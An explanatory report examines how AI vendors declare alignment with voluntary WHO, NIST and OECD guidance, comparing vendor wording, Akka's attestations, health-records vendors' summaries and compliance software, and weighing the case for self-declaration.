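# Self-declared compliance with voluntary AI guidance from WHO, NIST and the OECD, and whether it can be verified

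## What the WHO, NIST and OECD guidance asks, and what declaring compliance means

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems often tell customers that their products or practices follow guidance from an official body. Three such bodies are the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency; and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinate economic policy. Their AI guidance is soft law, meaning official recommendations that nobody has a legal duty to follow. Usually the company itself, rather than an outsider, judges whether it has followed the recommendations. When it announces its conclusion, it is making a self-declaration, which some writers call self-attestation or self-certification.

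A typical self-declaration is "our AI is aligned with the NIST AI RMF" (NIST's AI Risk Management Framework). The words "aligned with" make this an alignment claim, in which the company does not state that it has met every part of the framework. Whether the claim is true depends on the framework's text, which NIST wrote so that companies could use it in very different ways.

### NIST's framework

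NIST wrote its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* because Congress had directed it to, and released it on 26 January 2023. The framework is for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. In the release announcement, NIST called it "a guidance document for voluntary use" and said the work had taken eighteen months and drawn about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

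NIST divides the management of AI risk into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and staff training. Map covers working out what a particular system is for and whom it could help or hurt. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks found, including whether to go ahead with the system at all. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are usually a sentence or two describing something that should be the case. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the online edition of this part of the framework, lists 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

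| Function | Categories | Subcategories | An example, by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | 2.1: the organisation documents who is responsible for AI risk, and its staff know |
| Map | 5 | 18 | 1.5: the organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate and writes it down |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | 2.5: the system "is demonstrated to be valid and reliable" |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | 1.3: the organisation plans a response to each high-priority risk |
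| Total | 19 | 72 | |

These are outcomes, and NIST deliberately leaves open how to reach them. It offers suggestions in a companion document, the Playbook. In its frequently asked questions, NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of these suggestions as apply to their case. It gives users much the same freedom with the framework itself, where some organisations "may choose to select from among the categories and subcategories" and others may apply them all. It adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". So a company that did eight subcategories well and left the other sixty-four alone has used the framework in a way that NIST expressly allows.

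The company also sets the standard it has to meet. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its aims. It says organisations should follow their sector's rules where those exist and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics, and the threshold for each, to human judgement. The passage closest to a direct instruction, in the first part of the document, says that an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already happening, until it can manage the risk. Someone in the organisation still has to decide when the risk has become unacceptable.

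In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises the draft, which listed twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and more than 400 possible actions against them. The risks include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a lower barrier to hacking, and hateful or stereotyping content. The final version kept the twelve risks but had far fewer actions, more than 200 according to *NIST's New Generative AI Profile* (2024), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. These actions are also suggestions. NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, presents the profile as a way to help organisations choose actions that fit their own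 goals and priorities.

### WHO's guidance on AI for health

WHO published its main text, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, in 2021 after eighteen months of deliberation among experts, according to its web page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, ran an expert group on AI for health with WHO and issued its own edition of the text a year later.

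The ITU's 2022 edition of *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* sets out six principles. AI for health should: protect people's autonomy; serve their well-being and safety, and the public interest; be transparent and understandable; have someone accountable for what it does; include everyone fairly; and respond to real needs and be sustainable. The experts wrote that "it is hoped" that governments, technology developers, companies, civil society and intergovernmental organisations will use these principles as a basis for their own ethical approaches. The ITU classes the publication as informative and places mandatory provisions outside its scope.

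Under its principles, WHO lists considerations in an annex, with separate parts for developers, health ministries and health-care providers. The developers' part follows a product through design, development, deployment and later improvement. The providers' part includes questions, such as whether the technology is necessary and appropriate. The considerations are the smallest units of WHO's guidance, but they are not numbered or worded as outcomes, whereas NIST did both for its subcategories. A vendor's claim to follow WHO's principles is therefore much vaguer than a claim to meet NIST's Measure 2.5.

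WHO's second text, on regulation, appeared in 2023 and is closer to what a hospital would want to know before buying a system. The ITU edition, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022), covers six areas: documentation and transparency, risk management over a product's whole life, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy, and engagement among the parties involved. Under its validation guidance, developers should consider testing a system on an external dataset that is independent of the data used to train and first test it, and that represents the patients and settings where it will be used. Randomised trials may be right for the highest-risk tools, while a prospective study against a suitable comparison group may be enough for others. Systems should also be monitored more closely for a period after launch.

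Nearly all of this is phrased with the verb "consider". Developers "should consider" whether their data are good enough, for example, and the wording is similar across the six areas. Under a literal reading, a vendor that thought about external validation but skipped it because it cost too much has done what the working group asked, though the group surely hoped for more. The group also described the overview as "not intended as guidance or as a regulatory framework or policy", so a vendor that declares its product "compliant with WHO's regulatory considerations" is declaring compliance with a discussion paper. The group meant the paper as a resource for developers, regulators, manufacturers and health practitioners.

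In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which are generative models that handle more than one kind of material, such as text and images. This guidance is in the same series as the 2021 ethics guidance. WHO also lists a framework on generating evidence for AI-based medical devices, meant for the developers and researchers who train, validate and evaluate them. A vendor that writes "in line with WHO guidance" without naming a document could mean any of at least four, one of which was not intended as guidance.

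### The OECD principles

The OECD's text is the shortest and the most general. Its governing council adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019 and updated it in 2024. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that sign up to it make a political commitment. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, summarises its five values-based principles: AI should benefit people and the planet, be designed to respect human rights and the rule of law, be transparent and explainable, and work robustly and securely. Those who deploy it should also be accountable for it. The principles are for "AI actors", a term that NIST borrowed from the OECD and that covers every organisation or person with an active part in an AI system's life, including those who only operate one. The text also makes recommendations to governments.

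The OECD does not divide its principles into smaller requirements. Etemad calls them "too abstract" and finds they offer little help with validating compliance. Etemad's company, Scitus Solutions, has an interest in this criticism because it has built a more detailed compliance framework for Canadian organisations on top of NIST's. Still, the criticism seems right. A test result could show that a sepsis alarm fails to "benefit people and planet" only if the alarm were so bad that people would reject it without the principle.

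NIST's framework adapts its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and uses a slightly modified OECD scheme for the stages of a system's life cycle. The OECD lists the framework in its database of national AI policies, where an entry from May 2026, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), classifies it as non-binding and voluntary.

### Whether any of the three approves products

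WHO, NIST and the OECD do not run certification schemes for their AI guidance, so the name NIST or WHO in a sales document does not mean that the body has looked at the product. Certification is a third party's written confirmation, under a defined scheme, that something meets stated requirements.

NIST states at the front of the framework that mentioning a commercial product does not imply endorsement. On the day it released the framework, NIST also published statements from organisations that had already committed to use or promote it, though these remain the organisations' own statements. It also keeps an online page of examples of how others use the framework. Similarly, the OECD publishes reports that companies write about themselves, but it does not vouch for their products.

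WHO is stricter. Its regulations, which all its member states have accepted, "expressly prohibit" it from endorsing particular organisations, products or services, according to its rules for websites that link to its own. Those rules allow links for information only. The rules on the name and emblem go back to the first World Health Assembly in 1948, which called for measures against unauthorised use, "in particular for commercial purposes". WHO's page about the emblem says that nobody may use the organisation's name, emblem or logo to promote specific companies or products. Anyone who wants to use the emblem needs written permission, and WHO does not allow its use in advertising. Most member states have laws to protect the emblem and the name.

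A vendor's web page that shows the WHO emblem beside the product therefore breaks the rules, regardless of the product. The sentence "our product follows WHO's six principles", without the emblem, is harder to judge. It may be true, but it also uses WHO's name to sell something, which the rule forbids if read strictly. It is unclear from the wording how far WHO would apply the rule to a line in a brochure.

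### Who checks, and what they check

If the official bodies do not check compliance, someone else has to, and people who work with standards classify assessments by who carries them out. Suppose a hospital is buying a tool that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. In a first-party assessment, the vendor's own staff go through the framework and record how well the company meets it. In a second-party assessment, the hospital asks for the vendor's test records or runs the tool on data from its own past patients. In a third-party assessment, an independent body with no stake in the sale, such as an audit firm or a testing laboratory, does the checking. A vendor's attestation about its own product is first-party by definition, even when it cites an outside framework.

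Under NIST's Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors", so colleagues from another team are enough. NIST notes that independent review can counter internal bias and conflicts of interest, but does not make it a condition of using the framework.

It matters just as much whether the claim is about process or performance. A process claim describes how an organisation works, such as who signs off, what it writes down and how often it reviews its decisions. A performance claim describes what a product does, such as how many sepsis cases it catches, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it does worse for some groups of patients. Hospitals care mostly about performance, but most of NIST's 72 subcategories are about process.

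NIST asks for a demonstration of something about the system itself in only three subcategories, all under Measure 2. Measure 2.3 covers performance in conditions similar to those where the system will be used, 2.5 covers validity and reliability, and 2.6 covers safety. The rest of Measure 2 is worded more loosely. Under 2.11, for example, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A company that found its sepsis tool missed twice as many cases among Black patients as among white patients, and documented this, would have met 2.11. It would then be expected to rank the problem and respond to it under other subcategories, but NIST lists "accepting" a risk as one possible response.

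Even the safety requirement in 2.6 depends on the company's own choices, because the remaining risk must not exceed "the risk tolerance", which the company sets itself under Map 1.5. Two vendors could both truthfully claim to meet 2.6 with sepsis tools of very different quality if the vendor of the worse tool had set a higher risk tolerance.

An independent assessor does not automatically solve this problem, because who checks is a separate matter from what they check. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, offers third-party certification, but the certificate covers the management system, so a hospital learns little from it about how many cases the tool will miss. A hospital that tests the tool on its own records is only a second party, with a stake in the outcome, but it learns much more about missed cases.

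A vendor that says "Our AI is aligned with the NIST AI RMF" could mean that somebody at the company read the framework and arranged the company's policies under its four headings, that the company picked some subcategories and can show documents for them, or that it has worked through all 72 subcategories for this product. All of these would count as alignment in ordinary speech, and nothing NIST wrote rules out even the weakest. The sentence cannot mean that the product has reached a level of quality laid down by NIST, because the framework sets no such level.

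Saying that "our AI" complies with NIST's framework is also slightly inaccurate, because more than a quarter of the subcategories apply to the organisation, not the tool. These belong to the Govern function, which NIST writes applies to an organisation's risk management as a whole, while organisations can apply the other three functions to particular systems. Govern covers matters such as lines of communication and staff training, which a sepsis tool cannot have.

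NIST describes profiles that would make such claims more exact. A Current Profile describes the outcomes an organisation achieves now, a Target Profile describes those it wants to achieve, and comparing the two shows the gaps. For example, a vendor could state that it assessed a named version of its sepsis tool against all 72 subcategories of AI RMF 1.0 on a given date and met 61 of them. It could attach the list and the risk tolerance it used, so that anyone could ask about the other 11. However, NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so two vendors' lists might not be comparable, and vendors need not publish them.

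When NIST released the framework, it did not know whether meeting the outcomes makes AI systems better. It left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure any improvement in trustworthiness, to future work. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself change an organisation's culture or incentives.

### The revision of the framework

NIST is now revising the text that all these claims refer to, according to a note above the online edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023). The note also mentions the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision was still under way in August 2026, with no date for the new text.

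If NIST carries out that instruction literally, some of the 72 subcategories will have to change. Govern 3 is a category about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and in Map 1.2 NIST asks for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, may also go, though the plan refers only to climate change. NIST's version numbers are meant to track such changes, with a new whole number for a major revision and a new decimal for a minor one. They help only if vendors cite them, and vendors typically don't when they claim alignment.

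A revised NIST AI RMF could well have a new name too, the SI RMF. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey in *AI by any other name?* Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". NIST has followed the order. Its topic page on the field, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NIST (2026) used "SI" throughout its 9 November announcement of a draft report on attacks against machine learning. A hospital that reads "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" in a contract a year from now will have to ask which version the vendor meant.

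## What AI vendors claim and what evidence they attach

Customers usually see these claims before a contract. Many software companies run a trust centre, a part of their website that gathers security certificates, policies and compliance statements, often with a badge for each framework. Some also publish attestations, signed documents about how the company follows a particular framework. Others make the claim on a marketing page or privately, in answer to a hospital's or bank's supplier questionnaire. In each case the vendor chooses the wording, and a small change in wording can greatly change the claim.

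### From "informed by" to "certified"

"Informed by" is the weakest of the common phrases. *Intervention Risk Management Practices*, from the health-records software vendor EHRYourWay, describes the company's practices as "informed by industry standards", including the NIST AI RMF. This commits EHRYourWay only to having taken the framework into account. A customer could disprove the claim only by showing that nobody at the company had used the framework at all.

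"Aligned with" implies some correspondence with the text, but vendors use it for very different degrees of effort. MIE, another seller of health-records software, writes in *Intervention Risk Management for Predictive Decision Support Interventions with AI* that it aligns itself with the framework's principles while "selectively implementing aspects based on specific needs and resources". Akka, which sells a platform for building AI agents, calls itself "fully aligned".

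Sometimes a vendor copies a framework's wording without saying that it follows the framework. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Autonomous Technologies Governance*, a trust-centre entry from the dental software company Henry Schein One, states that "mechanisms exist" to ensure that the company's policies for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks are "in place, transparent and implemented effectively". This is almost word for word the first category of NIST's Govern function. Henry Schein One presents NIST's goal for organisations as something it has already achieved, without naming any of the mechanisms.

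"Compliant with" should mean that the vendor meets every requirement, so it is a riskier phrase for the vendor because it is easier to disprove and a false claim can bring legal liability. But NIST's framework has no requirements in the ordinary sense, so a careful writer has to retract the word. Kontent.ai, which sells content-management software, titles a page *Kontent.ai complies with NIST AI RMF*. Further down, the company describes its document as "not a checklist but rather a set of voluntary suggestions" and commits only to making "an extra effort to follow these recommendations". Akka calls itself compliant with a voluntary UK government code on AI, but reports that two of its controls are still at medium risk and that it plans to treat them.

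"Certified" should mean that a third party has confirmed something, but the buyer has to ask what. NIST offers no certificate, but a private company can write its own standard and certify customers against it. TrustArc does this with its *Responsible AI Certification*. Its standard "incorporates principles from leading industry standards such as NIST and OECD", and the customer gets a letter of attestation to show to others. A company that passes can truthfully call itself certified by TrustArc, but it would be false to call itself "NIST-certified".

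A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is stronger evidence than a vendor's own declaration because an outside auditor issues it after checking the company against published requirements. ioki lists one in its trust centre, but visitors have to request access to see it. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, marks ISO/IEC 42001 as "audit scheduled" in its *Trust Center*, next to the security standards for which it has already been audited.

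Third parties can also turn a vendor's claim into a stronger one. TrustAtlas' *AI vendors aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an unsigned directory of several dozen companies, correctly warns that alignment is "self-declared rather than certified". But the buyer's checklist on the same page states that "Holding NIST AI RMF is a meaningful baseline", as if the framework were a certificate that a company could hold.

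### Akka's attestation

*NIST SP AI 100-1 NIST AI Risk Management Framework Compliance Attestation* (Nash, 2026) makes the fullest claim of alignment. Michael Nash, Akka's chief information security officer, prepared and signed the document on 20 April 2026. He reports that Akka has implemented all 14 of the framework's controls and that the risk remaining with each control in place is low.

Nash based the determination on the 14 controls, the company's AI Review Board, and the inclusion of AI risk management in Akka's wider system for managing information security. He describes the board as having "CISO-level leadership", and CISO is his own job title, so he seems to be vouching partly for a body he leads. He names no outside assessor of the NIST claim.

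The 14 controls are hard to identify, because Nash does not list them and NIST does not divide its framework into 14 parts of any kind. Nash describes nineteen practices under the framework's four functions, such as an inventory of AI systems and a procedure for AI incidents. Most are sensible and close to what NIST asks for, but he mentions neither the company's risk tolerance (Map 1.5) nor the environmental impact of AI (Measure 2.12). Akka's internal records may cover both, but a customer who has only the attestation cannot know, and would see no hint in the words "fully aligned" that anything might be missing.

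The low-risk rating is also odd. NIST writes about the risks that an AI system poses to people, organisations and society, whereas Akka rates the controls themselves and publishes no scale for the ratings. ISO/IEC 23894 is very similar guidance on managing AI risk, but Akka rates all 18 of its controls for that standard as medium, partly because of "the guidance nature of the standard". It rates every control for the NIST AI RMF as low, although that is guidance too. A customer can't learn from either set of ratings how often an agent built on Akka's platform does something wrong.

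Nash lists ten kinds of evidence, most of them internal records such as board minutes, risk scores, monitoring dashboards and incident logs. The main independent item is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls in areas such as security. Customers can read it under a non-disclosure agreement. Akka's report covers security, availability and confidentiality, so it is not evidence about bias or accuracy. Nash also cites audit documents for Amazon's cloud infrastructure, which provide even less evidence about Akka's AI.

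Nash describes the company's AI policy as publicly available. But Akka's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System Compliance Attestation* (2026), which he signed the same day, lists the policy among the documents that qualified parties can see under a non-disclosure agreement. The policy is also missing from the list of public policies in Akka's index to its trust centre. Nash writes about accuracy monitoring, adversarial tests and bias assessments, but gives no result, threshold or date for any of them.

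In the ISO attestation, Nash states that Akka has no third-party certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, that the document is a self-assessment, and that it is not "a guarantee of absolute compliance or an invitation to audit without prior agreement". He includes no such caveat in the NIST attestation, where he tells customers that they can rely on Akka's alignment as "evidence of a mature, risk-aware AI governance programme". The difference may be because customers know ISO certificates exist and will ask for one, whereas no NIST certificate exists.

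Akka covers the generative AI profile in a separate document, *NIST AI 600-1 Attestation* (2026), also signed by Nash on 20 April. The company claims to have implemented all 53 controls, covering "all ten risk domains" of the profile. NIST's profile has twelve risks, and Akka's ten domains are mostly management topics, such as governance, testing and monitoring. The attestation does not mention two of NIST's risks, environmental impacts and intellectual property. Akka also cites Articles 29 and 30 of the EU's AI Act for the duty to label AI-generated content, but that duty is in Article 50. Articles 29 and 30 cover how governments approve the bodies that assess high-risk systems. A customer's lawyer would notice this error quickly, so it is doubtful that anyone outside the company reviewed the text.

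Akka says its compliance with other frameworks, including the AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, satisfies most of the 53 controls. Under a heading about third-party evidence, it lists four items of "independent assurance": a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate, its own alignment with the AI Act and its own alignment with the NIST AI RMF. Akka explains in its AI Act attestation that this claim rests partly on the NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 claims, and the evidence for the NIST claim includes the ISO/IEC 42001 records. Several of these attestations therefore depend on one another, and a customer who traces them back is left with Nash's judgement and files that Akka keeps. Even the security certificate is uncertain from the documents alone, because Akka calls itself certified under ISO/IEC 27001 in one attestation and "aligned" with it in the other two.

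By April 2026, Akka's index, written for AI tools and agents to read, listed 53 frameworks, including the OECD's AI principles, a Brazilian bill and Akka's own internal assurance framework. In a document that was online in September 2025, Akka had counted the NIST AI RMF among emerging standards that it was "tracking and monitoring". Akka could have made a lot of progress in those seven months, and nothing in the documents shows that Nash's claims are false. The claims are also much more useful than a badge because they include a responsible person's name, a date, a version of the framework and a scope, as well as statements that a determined customer could check. For example, Nash writes that the board signs off every AI system before it goes into production, so a customer under a non-disclosure agreement could pick a system and ask for the record of its sign-off.

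### Vendors of health AI

Health-records companies have had a regulatory reason to publish documents of this kind. ONC, the US federal office that certifies health-records software, required developers to publish a summary of how they manage the risks of "predictive decision support interventions", which are tools that learn from data to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. Developers had to address eight characteristics: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They did not have to use the NIST AI RMF. Developers also decide whether a feature falls under the rule, because ONC does not assess specific products against its definition, according to its *Decision Support Interventions*.

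EHRYourWay and MIE cite NIST in these summaries. RXNT also cites NIST in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which has the same title as NIST's document.

| Vendor | Exact wording | Scope | Date | Test result or outside assessor for the NIST claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRYourWay | "informed by industry standards including" NIST's framework | Five features, such as a note-writing assistant, built on other companies' models | None given | None |
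| MIE | "aligning with the principles outlined in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" | Decision-support tools on its Ozwell platform | None given | None |
| RXNT | "aligns with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)" | Two named tools, for summarising visits and for recording conversations | 23 June 2025 | None |

All three vendors make the claim about their products or how they manage those products' risks. Only RXNT gives a version number. It says it sets quantitative benchmarks for accuracy and fairness and tests its tools in simulations and real use, but it publishes no figures.

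MIE is the most revealing case because it goes into detail. It attributes the eight characteristics to NIST, although they come from the ONC rule and NIST's own list has seven. In its section on risk analysis, MIE describes evaluating its tools on relevant datasets for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. But in the section on mitigation, it writes that it "does not rely on representative datasets or automated systems" to ensure validity, fairness and the other characteristics. Instead, it expects clinicians to report faults they notice in daily use, and then looks for the cause. It adds that the ONC rule does not require it to disclose its metrics. Relying on clinicians to notice errors falls well short of the demonstration that NIST asks for in Measure 2.5. MIE's alignment claim may still be true, because it says it implements only parts of the framework.

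EHRYourWay does not train models. To deal with bias, it chooses "established AI vendors with published responsible AI practices" and asks clinicians to review the output. Part of its self-declaration therefore depends on the self-declarations of its suppliers, which include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

Two other companies wrote the same kind of summary without citing NIST, and theirs are more useful to a hospital. *Predictive DSI* (2025), from the records company Epic, describes tools that let a health system measure a model's performance on its own patients, by demographic group, and monitor it for changes once it is live. eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) describes pilots with selected providers, review by licensed clinicians, and a log of every hazard with the risk before and after controls. It cites ISO standards, one of which it misnumbers,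 and DCB-0129, an English standard for clinical risk in health software. Neither summary includes test results, but a hospital can ask to see the hazard log or run Epic's tools itself, while a claim to be "aligned with NIST" gives it very little to check.

A claim about measurement is easier to use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a service card for HealthScribe, which turns recordings of medical visits into notes. A service card is similar to a model card, a short document that states how a model was built and tested and what it is for. In the card, AWS states that it measures transcription by how closely the words match what a human listener hears. A clinic could repeat that test on twenty of its own consultations in an afternoon.

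Claims about WHO or the OECD are much harder to find among health vendors. None of the five records companies cites either body, but this is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, since all five were writing for an American regulator and had an obvious reason to cite American guidance. Leaders of health AI companies reacted mostly favourably when WHO published its guidance on large models in January 2024, according to MedCity News' *How Are Healthcare AI Developers Responding to WHO's New Guidance on LLMs?*, but a favourable reaction is not a declaration that their products follow the guidance.

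The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes a channel that the OECD runs for companies to report on themselves. The reports cover a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023, not the OECD's own principles. The first reports came out in April 2025. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by a policy research centre, lists seventeen organisations that submitted them, including OpenAI, Google, Fujitsu and a preparatory school, but no specialist in health AI.

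Guidance can also shape what a vendor writes even when the vendor doesn't name it. In *Responsible AI in Healthcare*, Bhatia sets out seven principles for GE HealthCare, which makes scanners and other medical equipment. They match NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI almost exactly, including phrases like "Fairness with Harmful Bias Managed", but Bhatia never mentions NIST. Searching for the framework's name would therefore miss GE HealthCare. The company also writes, in *A framework to help advance Responsible AI in healthcare*, that certifications "do not replace continued governance, validation, monitoring, and improvement".

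### Software that maps documents to the framework

Vendors can buy software that helps them produce these claims. Vanta, one of the larger sellers, offers the NIST AI RMF as one of many frameworks. Its software presents the framework as a list of requirements and tracks which ones the vendor has attached evidence to, such as a policy, a training record or data from its cloud account. Vanta also sells trust centres and a tool that automatically fills in security questionnaires, so a vendor can use one supplier for its evidence, its public page and its answers to customers.

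Customers can tailor the framework by "disabling irrelevant risk scenarios" and by "modifying how you demonstrate adherence". NIST allows this kind of selection, but two companies could delete different requirements and both still show a complete set, so an outsider would need to see the deletions to compare them.

Percentage scores can also be unclear. The trust centre of IIO, a company that offers "verifiable evidence for every claim", shows an "82% PASS" badge for ISO/IEC 42001. The company reports beneath the badge that it has implemented 25 of the 58 controls it has mapped, which is 43%. The 82% must count something else, perhaps work in progress. IIO also gives itself 75% for the NIST AI RMF.

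Suppose the maker of the sepsis tool maps Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, to a file called "AI fairness policy". The link shows that the policy exists and that somebody thought it relevant. This is somewhat useful, because the maker would have noticed if it had nothing to link, and a hospital now knows which file to ask for. But the link does not show whether anyone followed the policy or what they found. Software can check some facts directly, such as whether a database is encrypted, but it has no comparable way to judge the quality of a fairness review, and a large part of the framework calls for judgements like that.

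Buyers can get mapping software too. PromptArmor's *NIST AI RMF* advertises a service that tracks more than 10,000 vendors, scores each on 26 kinds of risk and links the findings to NIST's subcategories. Some of the scoring covers the product itself, such as its vulnerability to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions make an AI system misbehave. Much of the rest covers which policies a vendor has. Where the evidence for a policy is the vendor's own published statement, the service only repeats the vendor's self-declaration with a subcategory number attached.

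Vendors' compliance claims also depend on the evidence being real. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up selling compliance software, of fabricating evidence. deepdelver's *Delve* alleged that the company gave customers records of board meetings and tests that never happened. The accusations concern SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, for which customers were supposed to get an independent audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications. Delve's listing on the AWS marketplace also offered support for the NIST AI RMF and help with filling out security questionnaires. AI RMF claims don't have to be audited, so fabricated evidence for one would have been even less likely to be caught.

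## The case for relying on self-declaration

Relying on self-declarations can make sense even if some vendors are dishonest, as long as a declaration is more useful to a buyer than what the buyer would otherwise have, which for many AI products is a sales brochure. The main supporters of this view are the organizations that write voluntary frameworks, the officials who sponsor them, and industry. For instance, *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), from Business at OECD, the group that represents business at the OECD, describes voluntary reporting as a way to "encourage transparency and accountability". Supporters mainly argue that flexible frameworks suit firms and uses that no single test could cover, that small vendors can afford them, that they give buyers and sellers the same questions, and that a company can be held to a public statement.

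### Flexibility

A sepsis alarm, a loan-scoring program and a railway chatbot have almost nothing in common that a single test could measure. NIST avoids this problem by setting open-ended outcomes, which also means it doesn't have to rewrite its framework whenever the technology changes. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, under which a system's duties depend mainly on whether its intended purpose is on a list legislators wrote in advance. Dhiman cites scholars who argue that the Act's categories can misjudge risk and fit general-purpose AI badly. In May 2026 EU negotiators also agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Hospitals that want their vendors to follow a framework in the meantime can use NIST's, which has been available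 since January 2023.

Voluntary guidance also gives companies room to experiment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) are critical of such guidance overall, but they grant that it lets companies try different ways of meeting a commitment, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and work the same way in countries with different laws.

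A hospital could reasonably say that it doesn't need a test that also works for loan scoring. It needs performance figures for one sepsis tool, and the vendor can produce them. NIST leaves room for this, since a vendor can pick the metric that suits its product and report the result under Measure 2.5. That justifies NIST's decision not to fix one number for everyone, but it doesn't justify a vendor not disclosing the number it chose. EHRYourWay, MIE and RXNT all published their NIST claims without one.

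### Cost

Vendors have to pay for independent audits repeatedly, while a self-declaration mostly takes their own staff's time. According to Dhiman, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year, and the standard has 38 controls. A large company can spread the expense over many customers, but a start-up with one product and eight staff cannot. If hospitals bought only from certified vendors, they would probably end up with fewer, larger ones, and some useful tools would never reach patients.

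The OECD made a similar argument when it simplified its reporting framework for AI companies in May 2026. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, argued that letting many kinds of organisation show their attention to security and accountability would help AI spread to "firms of all sizes" (OECD, 2026). Colorado's AI law also made allowances for small firms, exempting companies with fewer than fifty employees from several of the duties it placed on users of high-risk AI, if they met certain conditions (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

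A careless vendor can declare compliance as easily as a careful one. Suppose one company has tested its sepsis tool on five hospitals' records and another has tested nothing. If both can write "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" in an afternoon, the claim doesn't help a buyer tell them apart. Wang and colleagues note that a company can claim to follow voluntary measures while implementing only some or none of them, and that its public commitment can still give the impression of significant action.

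One argument for self-declaration is that it improves the company even when the buyer learns little from it. Participants in the OECD's reporting described several internal benefits, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first 24 reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI or its governance. They suggest that reporting may push organisations with immature processes to improve them, and give more experienced ones a chance to coordinate. This is plausible, because a manager who has to write down who handles AI incidents may discover that nobody has been assigned the job. But the evidence comes largely from the accounts of companies that chose to take part, and vendors with nothing to report would probably have stayed away.

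The other reply is that a false claim, though easy to make, can have serious consequences later for whoever made it. That depends on whether somebody notices and how the law treats the claim.

### Shared questions and the Hiroshima reports

Many buyers don't know what to ask about AI. A framework gives them questions, and vendors that know the questions in advance can prepare one set of answers for all their customers. NIST's numbering helps, because a hospital that requests the records behind Measure 2.11 is asking every vendor about the same thing, fairness and bias. Companies that use the OECD's Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework go further and publish their answers to a fixed set of questions, so readers get many pages of text instead of only a claim to be "aligned".

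The questions come from the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which has eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring whether companies applied the code. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the framework in February 2025. Its first version had 39 questions in seven sections, as Bogen and colleagues describe:

- finding and evaluating risks
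- managing risks and keeping systems secure
- publishing what systems can and cannot do
- governance and the handling of incidents
- telling users when content is AI-generated
- research on safety
- benefits to society

Companies were supposed to explain their methods and name their policies, not just answer yes or no. In version 2.0, released in May 2026, the OECD distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it.

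By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea have each reported twice. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which had none in 2025 and held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched version 2.0. Two came from health companies, League in Canada and Ubie in Japan, so a hospital can now read two specialist vendors' answers.

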